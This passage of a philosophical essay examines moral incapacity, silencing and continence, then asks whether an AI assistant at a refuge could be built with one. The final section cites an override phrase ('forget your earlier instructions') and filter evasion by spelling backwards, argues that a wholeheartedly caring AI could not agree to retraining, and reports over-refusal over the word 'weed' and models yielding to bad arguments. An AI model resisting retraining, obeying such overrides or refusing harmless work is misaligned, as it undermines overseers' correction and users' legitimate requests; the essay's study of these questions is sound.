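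Vigani can also explain the shopkeeper's earlier struggle. Keeping the shop was a good project, and he had reason to pursue it as long as he could do so honestly. She imagines him saying sincerely that he did everything he could. He might have saved the shop by leaving cash sales off his tax return, but he never regarded that as an option.

Vigani still has to explain how an honest man who knows what fraud is could fail to see it as an option. She points out that the same fact can support either good or bad conduct, so it isn't enough to repeat that one fact stands out to him. When a reporter confronts a politician with photographs of his misconduct, for example, the truth of the accusation could be a reason to admit it or a reason to lie. Vigani therefore thinks that virtuous people differ from others in their construal of the situation, meaning what they take the situation as a whole to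 be.

Vigani takes this idea from psychology. People notice some features of a situation and overlook others, and they interpret what they notice using mental representations called schemas. Whether someone uses a schema depends on whether they have it in memory, how easily it comes to mind, and how well it fits what they have noticed. She regards a person's conception of how to live as a complex schema that directs their attention and affects how they interpret what they see.

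The virtuous finder's ideas about how to acquire things don't include taking other people's property, so she sees the dropped hundred-dollar bill only as an occasion to help. A continent finder's ideas leave a little room for taking it, so he is also drawn to seeing the bill as an occasion to enrich himself. Each way of seeing it gives him access to different reasons, and Vigani thinks he is struggling over what kind of situation he is in rather than which reasons weigh more.

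People with a deep fear of rejection provide some evidence for this. They tend to see rejection in a partner's ambiguous behaviour, and then think they have a reason to be hostile. Vigani uses them to show that people's construals affect what reasons they take themselves to have. But these people are often wrong about their partners, so a construal can hide good reasons as well as bad ones. She accepts that construals can be mistaken, and holds that when virtue clearly requires something, there is a correct construal. Psychology can make silencing more believable as a mental process, but it can't establish whether the shopkeeper is right to give the shop no weight.

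Vigani's reply shows how the shopkeeper can struggle for his shop, close it honestly and grieve for it without contradicting himself. Similarly, a chess player may badly want to win and still not count moving a piece while her opponent is out of the room as a way of winning. She will be sorry if she loses, and nobody would conclude that she never cared about the game. The reply gives less support to McDowell's view. If "no genuine loss" means only that the shopkeeper has no reason to cheat, it repeats the claim that honesty silences such reasons without giving further grounds for believing it.

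The explanation by construal is also less secure once somebody spells out the dishonest option. Suppose the shopkeeper's accountant tells him that leaving out the cash sales for one year would save the shop, and that nobody would notice. For months he has looked at his van, his lease and his old stock as possible ways to save the shop, so he easily sees things that way. Vigani has to say that the shopkeeper understands the suggestion without feeling its attraction. This is probably true of many honest people, but others who would never sign a false return might admit to being briefly tempted.

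### From sorrow to temptation

Haug argues that Vigani's position is inconsistent. If only what is noble has value here, then the shopkeeper has lost something that merely seemed valuable, and his grief is understandable but unwarranted. If the shop was valuable and he knows it, then he sees value in what he gave up, which silencing was supposed to rule out.

Vigani could reply that something may be worth having without giving anyone a reason to cheat for it. This is consistent as long as "genuine loss" is a technical term for a loss that counts as a reason. Such a mild view is harder to attribute to McDowell, since Haug also quotes him as saying that missing a pleasure is "no loss at all" if enjoying it would have been wrong.

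Haug's main argument is a dilemma for anyone who wants to distinguish sharply between virtue and self-control, his term for continence. He develops it with an example from Marcia Baron. A man at the scene of an accident can help either his wife or a stranger first. His wife is in pain but not in danger, while the stranger will die without immediate help. Virtue clearly requires him to help the stranger first.

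It is hard to believe that the husband gives up nothing of value by leaving his wife in pain, as McDowell's view of loss implies. So Haug supposes that her pain is a real loss and that the husband is justifiably angry or distressed about it. Citing reviews of decades of psychological research, Haug argues that in human beings such emotions usually bring a desire to do something about their cause. Having this desire is part of being a good husband. We would think less of a man who was upset that a locked door kept him from his injured wife but had no desire to open it. A good husband can't stop having this desire as soon as virtue requires him to help someone else. So the husband at the accident will probably want to go to his wife first and will have to resist that desire, as a self-controlled person does.

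Haug concludes that anyone who accepts that a virtuous person can lose something by doing right has no principled reason to say that virtuous people are never tempted. Virtue and self-control then differ only in degree, for instance in how strong or frequent the temptation is. He agrees that training might break the link between distress and desire in someone who faced such choices regularly, as a paramedic might. But he thinks it would be absurd to expect this of a man who may face one such choice in his life.

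Baxley wants to say that a virtuous person can lose something by doing right, yet not be tempted to do otherwise. In an example that Haug discusses, a temperate person sees that a third martini would be delicious but isn't tempted to drink it. Baxley explains the lack of temptation partly by saying that the temperate person knows "ultimately there is no pleasure" in acting against virtue. Haug replies that if there is no pleasure in it, the temperate person gives up nothing by refusing the martini, so Baxley has gone back to the view she set out to reject.

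Schuster has a better way to separate cost from temptation. Veronica is judging an art competition that her daughter has entered. The girl lacks confidence, and her work isn't good enough for a prize. Veronica judges fairly and isn't tempted to cheat, but judging fairly pains her. Schuster calls this evaluative conflict, because she values two things that she can't protect together. Another mother might be tempted to cheat, which would be motivational conflict. He thinks a virtuous person can have evaluative conflict but not motivational conflict. Veronica understands that her only way to protect her daughter is "to cheat in order to spare my child's feelings", and a good person would not be drawn to that.

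This works well for Veronica and the shopkeeper, because each would have to do something plainly dishonest to do wrong, and each can act on their distress in honest ways. Veronica can think about how to comfort her daughter, and the shopkeeper can call the bank again. The husband's case is harder, because he would do wrong just by going to his wife when she cries out, as he would on any other day. He might take a step towards her before he has thought about the stranger. Schuster could answer that the husband will stop wanting to go once he realises that it means leaving someone to die, but people's impulses don't always change as quickly as their understanding. Schuster allows that a general who must send soldiers to certain death might feel moved to protect them without being any less virtuous, though he suspects that a general who felt the loss without the temptation would be better still.

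Haug needs only one such case. If the husband is fully virtuous and still wants to go to his wife, freedom from temptation can't be what separates virtue from self-control. But it doesn't follow that every loss involves temptation. The shopkeeper may grieve for his shop for years without ever wishing he had falsified a tax return.

### Getting out of bed

Scarre's *The continence of virtue* (2013) accepts Haug's conclusion. Scarre thinks virtue is continence that has matured with practice and become more stable, effective and self-aware. He imagines two neighbours, Jim and Jack, each enjoying a Sunday morning in bed when he remembers that he has promised to take his mother to visit someone in hospital. Both are tempted to stay in bed, but both get up. Jim is content to have done the right thing this time. Jack also wants to become someone who does such things gladly, and gets up partly because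 letting his mother down would be bad practice.

Scarre distinguishes three kinds of moral labour. Jim does occasional labour, resisting each temptation as it arises. Jack also does developmental labour, which should weaken later temptations. Even if he succeeds, he will need sustaining labour, because laziness, depression or an unusually strong temptation can undo good habits. Complacency is perhaps the greatest danger. Scarre therefore thinks that nobody outgrows the need for continence. He also thinks that Jack will deserve credit when good conduct comes easily to him, because he worked to make it easy.

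Scarre doubts that silencing adds anything to this account. He takes McDowell to allow that a virtuous person still feels the attraction of what she turns down. The continent person also feels that attraction and turns the option down. Scarre can't see what practical difference it makes to say that virtue silenced the reason in one case and overrode it in the other.

But Scarre himself describes such a difference when he discusses Stohr's television example. He thinks a virtuous woman could regret that her friend needed help just then, since she would have enjoyed the programme, and still have no wish to stay at home and watch it. He also expects virtuous people never to feel tempted to be grossly cruel to children or animals, although he wouldn't praise them for it. So even if people's characters differ only in degree, their attitudes to a particular act can differ sharply. Jack might be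 tempted to stay in bed every Sunday but never be tempted to steal from his mother.

### The lawyer who would not look away

Liberti (2022), in *Virtue and Continence*, agrees that virtuous people can grieve for what they give up, but she thinks they still understand their situation differently from continent people. Her main example is Ambrosoli, an Italian lawyer who uncovered the banker Sindona's fraudulent financial empire. Ambrosoli knew he was in danger and had several opportunities to ignore the fraud, but he continued his inquiry even after explicit threats. In 1979 an assassin killed him on behalf of the mafia.

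Liberti distinguishes strong and weak versions of the claim that virtue involves no genuine loss. On the strong version, Ambrosoli would have no regrets of any kind. On the weak version, which she defends, he can regret the circumstances that forced him to put his family at risk, but not his decision to pursue justice. A continent lawyer might act as Ambrosoli did but also regret the decision.

Liberti draws on the philosopher Jonathan Dancy to explain how Ambrosoli could love his family and still have no motive to give in. Dancy holds that the difference a consideration makes depends on the rest of the situation. A promise to help a friend move house normally counts in favour of helping, but not if the friend obtained it by threats. A book becomes far more valuable if it is the last copy on earth, although the book itself hasn't changed. Similarly, she argues, Ambrosoli's family remained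 valuable to him, but because he could protect them only by giving in to corruption, their safety didn't motivate him to do so.

Dancy's examples show that this is possible, but not that it is true of Ambrosoli. We can see why threats deprive a promise of its force, since people are supposed to make promises freely. It is less clear why the wrongness of corruption should stop a danger to his family from counting as a reason. Many people would say that the danger was an excellent reason to stop, and that they admire him partly because he carried on despite it.

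Liberti also thinks that virtuous and continent people deliberate about different questions. Ambrosoli has already decided that a life worth living is one in which he isn't corrupted, so he only has to work out how to live that way when his family is in danger. A continent lawyer may start from a vaguer thought, such as that he must do the virtuous thing, and then have to remind himself why he should refuse. This seems true of many people who waver. But a lawyer could have settled the question as firmly as Ambrosoli and still lie awake wishing he could give in. Liberti would have to say that this lawyer's knowledge is incomplete, and the only evidence for that would be his wish. If so, the difference in what the two men know depends on a difference in what they want, which Scarre can say is a matter of degree. Liberti allows that virtuous and continent people may also differ in other ways.

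### Which claims survive

Taken literally, McDowell's claim about loss is false. Ambrosoli lost his life and the shopkeeper loses his business, and neither has to deny this to refuse to do wrong. These cases don't refute the weaker claim that a person can recognise a serious loss and still see no reason to prevent it by doing wrong. That claim is most plausible when preventing the loss would require something like falsifying a tax return, and least plausible when the person would only have to go to his injured wife.

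Stohr's claim that virtue can require painful feelings also still holds, even if her test for continence is too strict. Haug and Scarre are probably right that no sharp line separates virtuous people from continent ones. Yet someone who often struggles with herself may still feel no temptation at all to do certain things. A moral incapacity doesn't depend on being free of temptation either, since the woman whose friend is in hiding may want to tell the police and still be unable to.

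## Is moral incapacity a form of rationality or a limitation?

The woman who can't tell the police where her friend is hiding has one fewer option than a neighbour who could. If telling would always be wrong, she has lost nothing worth having. But if telling might one day be right, her incapacity could stop her from doing what she should, and she may not find this out until then.

People who call her incapacity rational may mean that it is a correct response to her situation, because her friend trusted her and his trust rules out telling. Or they may mean only that it is sensible to have, like a lock on the front door, even though a lock will occasionally shut the owner out. An incapacity can be sensible to have without being the correct response on every occasion.

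### What her friend can count on

Before the friend tells the woman where he is going, he has to predict what she will do if the police question her. If she weighs her reasons, he must guess what the police might offer, how much she fears prison, and how easily she would believe a false story about him. If she is incapable of telling them, he needs to know only that. The police also have less reason to threaten someone if they know threats won't work.

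The woman's incapacity may also show that she has understood something about her friend. *Dimensions of Practical Necessity* (Bauer, Varga and Mieth 2017) describes Marya Schechtman's view that love binds people through a perception, not available to everyone, of value in the person they love. On this view, the woman sees something in her friend that the police can't see. Schechtman says that lovers knowingly take a risk when they rely on this perception. She discusses torch songs, in which a woman can't stop loving a man although she knows he is no good for her.

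A friend planning a murder could also count on the woman's silence, so her reliability is good for other people only if they deserve it.

### Questions that a good person would not open

Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher, thought it was a fault even to treat certain acts as options. In 1956 she protested against Oxford's decision to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had authorised the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to Joshua Stuchlik (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024), she regarded the bombings as mass murder and took the decision as evidence that the university's members could not affirm that murder is always to be condemned.

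Two years later, in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), she accused English moral philosophers of leaving it open whether good enough consequences could justify executing an innocent man. She wrote of anyone who thinks "in advance" that this is an open question: "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind."

Teichmann (2018), in *Are There Any Intrinsically Unjust Acts?*, argues that by "consideration" Anscombe means deliberation about what to do, so a person can exclude an act from consideration and still think about it. A just judge can discuss the execution of innocent people in a seminar, and can fear that she would order one if tortured. But when she is deciding how to stop a riot, she does not list it among her options. Teichmann calls this a negative habit. A person can have it without believing any general rule about what may go on such lists, just as he can sit down confidently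 without believing that no chair will ever collapse under him.

Anscombe also made an exception for people under pressure. A judge who wonders whether to give up the prisoner to a mob outside the courthouse is merely "a normally tempted human being". She objected to people who leave such a question open when nothing forces them to ask it.

She suspected that philosophers' invented emergencies lead people to decide, hypothetically, to do something bad, and that this makes them more willing to consent to similar acts when there is no emergency. She offered no evidence for this. It could well be true of an official who spends a training course deciding when he would order torture, but a student who works through the same examples might become more certain that she would refuse.

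Teichmann suggests a better defence by comparing practical wisdom with common sense about what to believe. A sensible person may say that nothing will induce her to believe that aliens abducted an American and returned him to earth. She has not investigated every report, but she would be gullible if she reopened the question each time she heard a new one. Practical wisdom might similarly let someone see, without examining every possible case, that no reason will ever justify executing an innocent man. Teichmann compares this conviction to what readers of Wittgenstein call hinge propositions, which people hold fixed so that they can question other things. People could in principle give up such a conviction, although nobody can now describe what would justify doing so.

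The comparison makes Anscombe's attitude look reasonable, but it doesn't prove that she was right about executions. She also argued that punishing a man known to be innocent is a paradigm case of injustice, so anyone who denies that it is unjust is only pretending not to understand the word. Teichmann replies that roasting a chicken is a paradigm case of preparing food, yet somebody might roast one as a prop for a play.

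Even if the execution would always be unjust, that alone would not explain why a good person never considers it. Teichmann imagines a tidy man whom the secret service asks to leave his flat in a mess, so that enemy agents will take him for an alcoholic. Leaving it in a mess is untidy whatever his motive, but a tidy man can still consider doing it.

### When a disaster seems to make the act right

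When Anscombe read her paper, someone asked about a government that must execute an innocent man or face a war with hydrogen bombs. She answered that people who would make such a threat probably wouldn't be satisfied with an execution. She also said nobody can know in advance that there are only two options, since the government might pretend to agree and arrange for the prisoner to escape.

Teichmann points out that if nobody can know the options in advance, nobody can know that there will be a way to avoid all wrongdoing. In a later essay, Anscombe suggested that a person who can't find such a way might not be good enough to find it. Teichmann objects that the person might only be short of time or not clever enough, and neither is a defect of character.

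Philippa Foot thought that absolute prohibitions, at least, could never conflict, because they concern only what people do intentionally. A person might have to choose between torturing one man and failing to prevent someone else from torturing another, but never between torturing one and torturing the other. If she is right, a person can always obey every prohibition by doing nothing. Moral incapacities are harder to reconcile, because people can also be unable to stand by, as Connie was when she could not walk past the bleeding child.

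Suppose the friend in hiding has caught a deadly and very contagious disease, and the woman knows he will start an epidemic unless she tells the police where he is. She can't reach him herself, and the police will shoot him on sight. Many people would say she ought to tell them.

If that is right, McDowell's virtuous person could reveal the secret, because virtue does not require her to keep it and so nothing silences the reasons for telling. But a lover of the kind Frankfurt describes may still be unable to bring herself to reveal it, even if she agrees that she should, and in that case her incapacity is plainly a limitation.

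McDowell's account may therefore seem preferable, because his virtuous person can always do what is right. But her friend must then trust her to judge when loyalty no longer requires silence. A woman with poor judgement might mistake an ordinary police story for an epidemic. Frankfurt's lover is more predictable because her silence does not depend on this judgement.

### A kind of feebleness

Williams observes that people usually mean it as a compliment when they say someone "could not" do something. But he also warns that an incapacity may instead be "a kind of feebleness", and he particularly has in mind people who could not even think of the act.

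Imagine a hospital clerk who would never think of disobeying an instruction. Her manager tells her to turn away patients without identity papers, and she turns away a man with chest pains. She isn't cruel. It just doesn't occur to her that she could let him in, so she never weighs his pain against her job. Her inability comes from her character as much as the loyal woman's does, but it expresses timidity.

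A firm incapacity can also be wicked. A landlord might find it unthinkable to let a room to a family of another race. He would refuse any rent they offered, feel no temptation to accept, and say sincerely that he "just couldn't". His prejudiced neighbours could rely on him completely. So the lack of temptation, indifference to bribes and reliability that we admire in the loyal woman can't be what makes her incapacity good.

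Oliver Hallich, also writing in the collection edited by Bauer and colleagues, thinks that statements like "I cannot" are misleading. On his view, a man who says "I cannot forgive you" means that forgiving would be a sign of bad character. The landlord would then be claiming that only a bad person would let the room to this family, which is false. Reading the landlord this way is useful because it gives us a claim to dispute. But it doesn't fit people who can't do what they believe a good person would do.

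### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

The best-known person of this kind is the narrator of Mark Twain's novel *Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a boy running away from an abusive home, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping slavery. Huck has grown up believing that slavery is right. His conscience troubles him, so he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in and meets two slave hunters. He says, "I tried to, but the words wouldn't come." Instead he tells them that the man on the raft is white, and leads them to believe it is his father, sick with smallpox.

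Huck's friendship with Jim makes him incapable of turning Jim in, and this incapacity saves Jim. But if Huck's conscience had made him just as incapable of lying to protect a runaway slave, Jim would have gone back to slavery, and Huck might have felt relieved. When he first decides to turn Jim in, he feels "easy and happy, and light as a feather".

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) uses the episode to illustrate a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He points out that people can be conscientious about bad principles, and that "rotten principles may be as difficult to keep as decent ones". But he doesn't recommend always following sympathy. In one of Bennett's examples, a sick child clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to a doctor. If she were so moved that she couldn't let go, her incapacity would come from love but would still be bad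 for him.

Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck feels only sympathy. Twain described the chapter as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". In the version he read aloud on tour in 1895, Huck adds that he couldn't tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Holton concludes that Huck does not act against a settled judgement. Huck and Jim have come to trust each other, and Huck already half recognises that this matters morally.

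On Holton's reading, Huck's conscience only monitors what he does, using whatever standards he has happened to pick up, however inconsistent. It would have tormented him whichever choice he made. In a passage Twain added in 1896, Huck loses patience and tells it, "You don't know right from wrong."

It does not follow that people would be better off without a conscience. Twain also wrote a story about a man who kills his conscience and then murders thirty-eight people in two weeks to settle old grudges.

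Huck's case is awkward for Williams, who took trying and failing as a sign that an incapacity is only psychological. Huck tried to speak and could not, like the woman who panics in front of anyone in uniform. Taylor (2002), in *Moral Incapacity and Huckleberry Finn*, argues that an incapacity like Huck's is moral because it is connected to a larger pattern of response in his life, whether or not any deliberation could express it. This explains well why Huck's silence is unlike stage fright. But the landlord's refusal also fits a pattern in his life, so we can use Taylor's account to judge whether an incapacity belongs to a person's character, but not whether the incapacity is good.

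Bennett also portrayed Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, as retaining his human sympathies while acting against them. Holton finds no evidence that Himmler had any sympathy for his victims. In the speech that Bennett quotes, Himmler called it "a crime against our own blood" to worry about them. Himmler wanted his men to treat pity for the people they were murdering as out of the question, which is how Anscombe thought a just person treats murder.

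### A thousand arguments for betrayal

An invented example can show when it is sensible to refuse even to consider an act. Suppose a woman hears 1,000 arguments for betraying someone, and only 2 are sound. She judges each argument correctly 95% of the time and acts on every argument that convinces her. A justified betrayal is 10 units better than keeping quiet, and an unjustified one is 100 units worse.

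If she considers every argument, she can expect to recognise 1.9 of the 2 sound ones, for a gain of 1.9 × 10 = 19. But she will also fall for 5% of the 998 unsound ones, or 49.9 of them, for a loss of 49.9 × 100 = 4,990. Overall she loses 4,971. If she refuses to consider any of them, she gains and loses nothing.

She does badly even though she is a good judge, because there are so many more unsound arguments than sound ones. Of the roughly 52 arguments that convince her, about 50 are unsound, so an argument for betrayal that convinces her has only about a 4% chance of being sound. To break even by considering every argument, she could make no more than about one mistake in 5,000. A perfect judge would gain 20 by considering every argument, so she would have no reason to refuse.

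The result also depends on how much good a justified betrayal does. Considering the arguments is better only if a justified betrayal is worth more than about 2,626 (4,990 divided by 1.9). Telling the police about a friend who is spreading a deadly disease could easily be worth that much. If each of the 2 justified betrayals were worth 10,000, the woman would gain 19,000 by considering the arguments and lose 4,990, so refusing to consider them would be a serious mistake.

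She might therefore decide to refuse ordinary arguments but listen whenever someone describes a disaster. But people who want to manipulate her will then describe disasters. If her exception attracted another 1,000 unsound arguments, she would expect to lose another 5,000, and a sound betrayal would have to be worth about 5,258 to make up for it.

The example rests on several assumptions. About 345 of the 1,000 arguments would have to be sound for her to break even at the original values, so refusing makes sense only if most arguments for the act are bad. That may be true of arguments for betraying friends, but a jury that refused to consider arguments for acquittal would be gravely unjust. The example also assumes that she is equally likely to misjudge sound and unsound arguments, but a skilful manipulator would choose the arguments most likely to fool her. Finally, someone who betrayed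 friends fifty times would probably lose the rest, so it is more realistic to imagine 1,000 people who each meet one argument.

It also assumes that she has to decide alone. Suppose instead that she acts only if two other people agree with her, and that they judge as well as she does but make their mistakes independently. All three would accept about 1.7 of the sound arguments, for a gain of about 17, and about 0.12 of the unsound ones, for a loss of about 12. Considering the arguments is now slightly better than refusing to. Consulting others is therefore another remedy for poor judgement, though in practice the same forged letter might deceive all three of them, and she may have nobody to ask while the police are at the door.

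A policy of refusal differs from what McDowell means by silencing, even when the numbers favour refusing. The woman adopts the policy although she accepts that betrayal is sometimes justified, and the reason for a justified betrayal keeps its weight of 10. She has only decided not to act on that reason, which is closer to Raz's exclusionary reasons. She may still be tempted, and she should abandon the policy if she learns that half of the arguments are sound. McDowell's virtuous person sees no reason to betray her friend when virtue clearly requires loyalty, and does not need to know how often she makes mistakes.

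The policy is also not a moral incapacity, because she could change her mind about it. But the calculation might give her a reason to become someone who could not betray a friend. If she succeeded, the 998 unsound arguments could not lead her to betray one, but she would also be unable to act on the 2 sound ones.

### Telling the good kind from the bad

An obvious test of whether a moral incapacity is rational is whether the person should in fact never do what she can't do. The landlord fails this test, and so does a boy who can't bring himself to help a runaway slave. McDowell would accept this test most readily, since he thinks a virtuous person sees a requirement only where there is one.

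The act the woman rules out is hard to describe. If "betrayal" just means wrongfully giving up a friend, nobody should ever do it, but she then has to decide whether telling the police would be wrongful before she knows whether it would be a betrayal. Anscombe noticed the same problem with murder. As Stuchlik explains in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, she denied that "murder" just means wrongful killing, because then nobody could use the thought "this would be murder" to work out that they should not do something. If the woman instead rules out telling the police where a friend is, she can easily recognise the act, but telling them will sometimes be right.

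A person can also be incapable of the sort of thing they should be incapable of, but for the wrong reason. A man might be unable to inform on anyone because his father beat him for telling tales. He will keep his friend's secret, but not because his friend trusts him. Moreau could say that the man has something more like a mental block than a moral incapacity.

Frankfurt would accept the test only for the few limits he thinks all rational people share. He even says that someone who knew exactly what morality commands would still have to decide how much to care about it. Williams could call the landlord prejudiced and cruel, but given his internalism about reasons, he might have to say that the landlord had no reason to let the room.

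Another test is whether the person was open to reasons when the incapacity formed, and whether she could still revise it. Twain's memories of his childhood show how a conscience can fail this test. In a passage that Holton quotes, he recalls that he never heard anyone criticise slavery, that the local newspapers printed nothing against it, and that the preachers taught that God approved of it. Huck didn't reason his way to his inability to betray Jim, but it has a better history, because it grew out of living with Jim, which gave him plenty of opportunity to find out what Jim was like.

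Williams, Frankfurt and McDowell could all accept some version of this test. Williams allows that deliberation can correct false beliefs, so if the landlord's refusal depends on false beliefs about the family, he may lose his incapacity when he learns the truth. Frankfurt thinks people should try to understand what they love, since it may not be what they thought. McDowell would hope that describing the family's situation to the landlord could get him to see them differently.

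Someone who is open to reasons may still reach a bad result, because they may hear only bad reasons. Being open to reasons also doesn't have to mean considering every argument as it arrives. Luther, for example, would consider arguments from scripture but not threats. Similarly, Anscombe's just person could admit that people could in principle give up her conviction against executing the innocent, and still refuse to reconsider it while a mob is outside.

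The remaining test, and the closest to Frankfurt's view, is whether the person endorses her incapacity when she reflects on it. He compares the authority of love to political authority, which is legitimate only if it comes from "the will of the governed". The woman in the torch song can't stop loving the man, but if she wishes she could, her love lacks that authority over her.

Endorsement gives the wrong answer about the landlord, who is quite happy with himself. It also does badly with Huck, at least just after he meets the slave hunters, when he thinks he failed to tell because he "hadn't the spunk of a rabbit". Later he turns against his conscience and comes closer to siding with what he did, but his inability to betray Jim was just as good before then. McDowell would therefore not accept endorsement as enough, and Williams would have no reason to think that it makes a feeble character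 admirable.

Of these tests, openness to reasons is probably the most useful in practice, because people can apply it to themselves without already knowing which acts are wrong. Long before the police arrive, the woman could ask herself whether anything her friend might do would release her from keeping his secrets. She might decide that planning a murder would, and tell him so. He could then rely on her to keep his other secrets. But if he did plan a murder, she might find that she still couldn't report him.

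## Could an AI system be designed to have a moral incapacity?

A refuge for people escaping violent partners uses an AI assistant that answers messages and can look up where each resident is staying. A man writes that he is worried about his wife and asks for her address, and the assistant politely declines. Several very different designs would produce this refusal, but only one would give the assistant anything like the incapacity of the woman who can't tell the police where her friend is.

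For some purposes the design makes no difference. Baum (2025, *Disentangling AI Alignment*) sets aside whether AI systems are moral agents and defines how ethical a system is by how much of its behaviour fits a given moral standard. By that measure, every assistant that declines has done equally well so far. But the designs would fail in different circumstances, so the refuge needs to know which design its assistant has.

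### Five assistants that keep the same secret

1. The first assistant writes out the address, and a separate program deletes it before the message leaves. This is like a hand over someone's mouth. It takes away an opportunity and has nothing to do with character. If the husband asks for the address spelled backwards, the program may miss it.
2. Developers have trained the second on thousands of refusals, until it refuses almost anything that resembles the requests in those examples. The nearest human counterpart is a phobia, which Williams calls a psychological incapacity. This assistant might refuse to give the address to an ambulance crew, yet give it to the husband if he found an unfamiliar way of asking.
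3. The third weighs reasons and counts disclosure as a cost of 1,000. This is the overriding view, and the assistant is only very reluctant. A husband who can invent a story worth 1,001 gets the address.
4. The fourth follows a rule that it must not act on anything a stranger offers as a reason for disclosure, whether the reason is worth 3 or 3,000. This is Raz's exclusionary reason. A request from the refuge's own doctor could still count, because the rule covers only strangers.
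5. The fifth has a settled concern for the residents, from which "I can't tell him" would follow if it deliberated. It need not go through the deliberation each time. Only this assistant would have a moral incapacity in Williams's sense.

A single refusal doesn't show how a model was designed to refuse. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) describes a small demonstration in which three versions of a model called Deepthought-8B refused the same harmful request. One had been trained on bare refusals, another on reasoning from detailed safety codes, and the third on reasoning from simple codes and example cases. The first gave no reasoning, while the other two wrote out correct reasoning. Yet even a good written argument might have no effect on whether a model refuses.

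A developer's published statement that something will "never" happen may not describe any of these designs. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the company's document on how its models should behave, and mentions "red-line principles". One of them is a commitment that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, the company will never use system messages (standing instructions to the model) to intentionally compromise objectivity. This is a promise rather than an incapacity, because it limits what the company does and the company could decide to withdraw it.

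### What each account asks of a machine

Steinberg's account requires the least, since the assistant would only have to judge that nothing should ever count as a reason for giving the husband the address. But that judgement would not stop the assistant from disclosing the address, just as it would not stop a person.

On Williams's account, the assistant must also have a character that could lead it to conclude, after deliberating, "I can't tell him", and the considerations in that deliberation must actually stop it from telling him. It must also be unable to drop the incapacity at will. If the husband can get the address by typing "forget your earlier instructions", the assistant had no incapacity. Losing the incapacity through retraining wouldn't show that the assistant never had it, since a woman's loyalty can also fade over several months.

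Frankfurt would ask whether the assistant cares about the residents and wants to go on caring. If it merely follows its strongest tendency, it is what he calls a wanton, even if it keeps secrets reliably. If it cares wholeheartedly, it could not agree to retraining that would remove its concern, just as the father could not take the pill that would end his love. This may be unwelcome to developers, who want to be able to correct a system that cares about the wrong things. But an assistant that couldn't agree to retraining need not sabotage it, since even the father could refuse the pill without attacking the doctor.

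McDowell would want the AI to have a sensitivity that no set of rules can capture. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) shows how such rules can go wrong. Arvan imagines developers who want an AI to satisfy human preferences, except preferences for the suffering of others. They define the excluded preferences as those for anything that causes people to scream, weep or show other signs of severe distress. The AI would then plausibly try to free all prisoners, stop the Allies from fighting the Nazis, and prevent parents from sending misbehaving children to their rooms. The developers could add exceptions, but McDowell would expect them to keep finding cases that needed more.

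Current language models learn largely from examples, which is closer to how McDowell thinks children learn. But Wittgenstein's pupil also learned from examples, and he went wrong only when the number series passed 1,000. An assistant could similarly refuse correctly in every training example and have learned something other than concern for the residents.

### The man who doesn't tell the joke

The fifth design may be impossible for now because existing AI systems may not be agents that can have the character. Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that AI systems could be moral agents in principle, even without consciousness, but that existing ones are not. Semler thinks they lack mental states and therefore can't act intentionally. If so, they can't have a moral incapacity either, since that is an inability to do something intentionally.

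Semler also argues that current systems don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. Developers commonly train a chatbot to produce the kinds of answer that people have rated highly. When the chatbot declines to write something racist, its reason, if it has one at all, is that raters ranked such answers low. Semler compares the chatbot to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. The man's reason for keeping quiet isn't a moral one, and Semler thinks the same is true of all the chatbot's reasons.

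Children also learn from praise and scolding. Semler replies that children come to reflect critically on moral principles, which this kind of training doesn't seem to teach. The comparison is also difficult because the man is thinking about the women when he decides not to tell the joke, but a chatbot in use need not represent its raters at all. Natural selection may explain why parents love their children, but parents don't look after them in order to spread their genes. Similarly, the ratings explain how the chatbot came to refuse, but they don't settle what it responds to now. It might be responding to the harm, the wording of the request, or something else, and we need experiments to find out.

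Semler raises two other problems that matter for the refuge. A system might recognise a moral reason and still fail to act on it, as a person with a severe addiction may fail to act on her own judgement. In a 2023 experiment that Semler describes, language models often abandoned correct answers when users pushed back with bad arguments. Newer models reason much better, but an assistant that a persistent husband can persuade still has no moral incapacity.

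### What the written reasoning does

Some developers train models to reason about safety rules before they answer, an approach called deliberative alignment. If it worked as intended, the rules would act as reasons. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) found that models that learn such reasoning from stronger models can pick up its patterns and still keep unsafe behaviour from before this training.

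The opposite failure occurs too. In an example from *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), a model trained with STAR-1, a method that teaches models to reason from a safety policy, refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed".

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether visible reasoning affects the decision to refuse. They gave four openly available models thousands of harmful and harmless requests. They then trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would refuse, using the model's internal state at the very start of its reasoning. The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 76% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar classifier that saw only the first word of the reasoning did little better than guessing.

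They then cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and had the model produce eight final answers from that point. Every model scored below 0.2 on a scale where 0 means all eight answers agree and coin flips would average 0.875. Most of the reasoning therefore came after the outcome was nearly fixed.

In 15% to 34% of the pieces of reasoning, the model appeared to switch at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. But 71% to 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer. When a switch did have an effect, it nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so the written reasons occasionally mattered.

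These results don't prove that the refusals were only habits. Connie ran to the bleeding child without deliberating, and anyone who knew her could have predicted it. Williams requires only that deliberation be possible, so an early decision is compatible with a moral incapacity. The important question is whether the early decision responds to danger to people or to words like "weed", and we can't answer it from the classifier.

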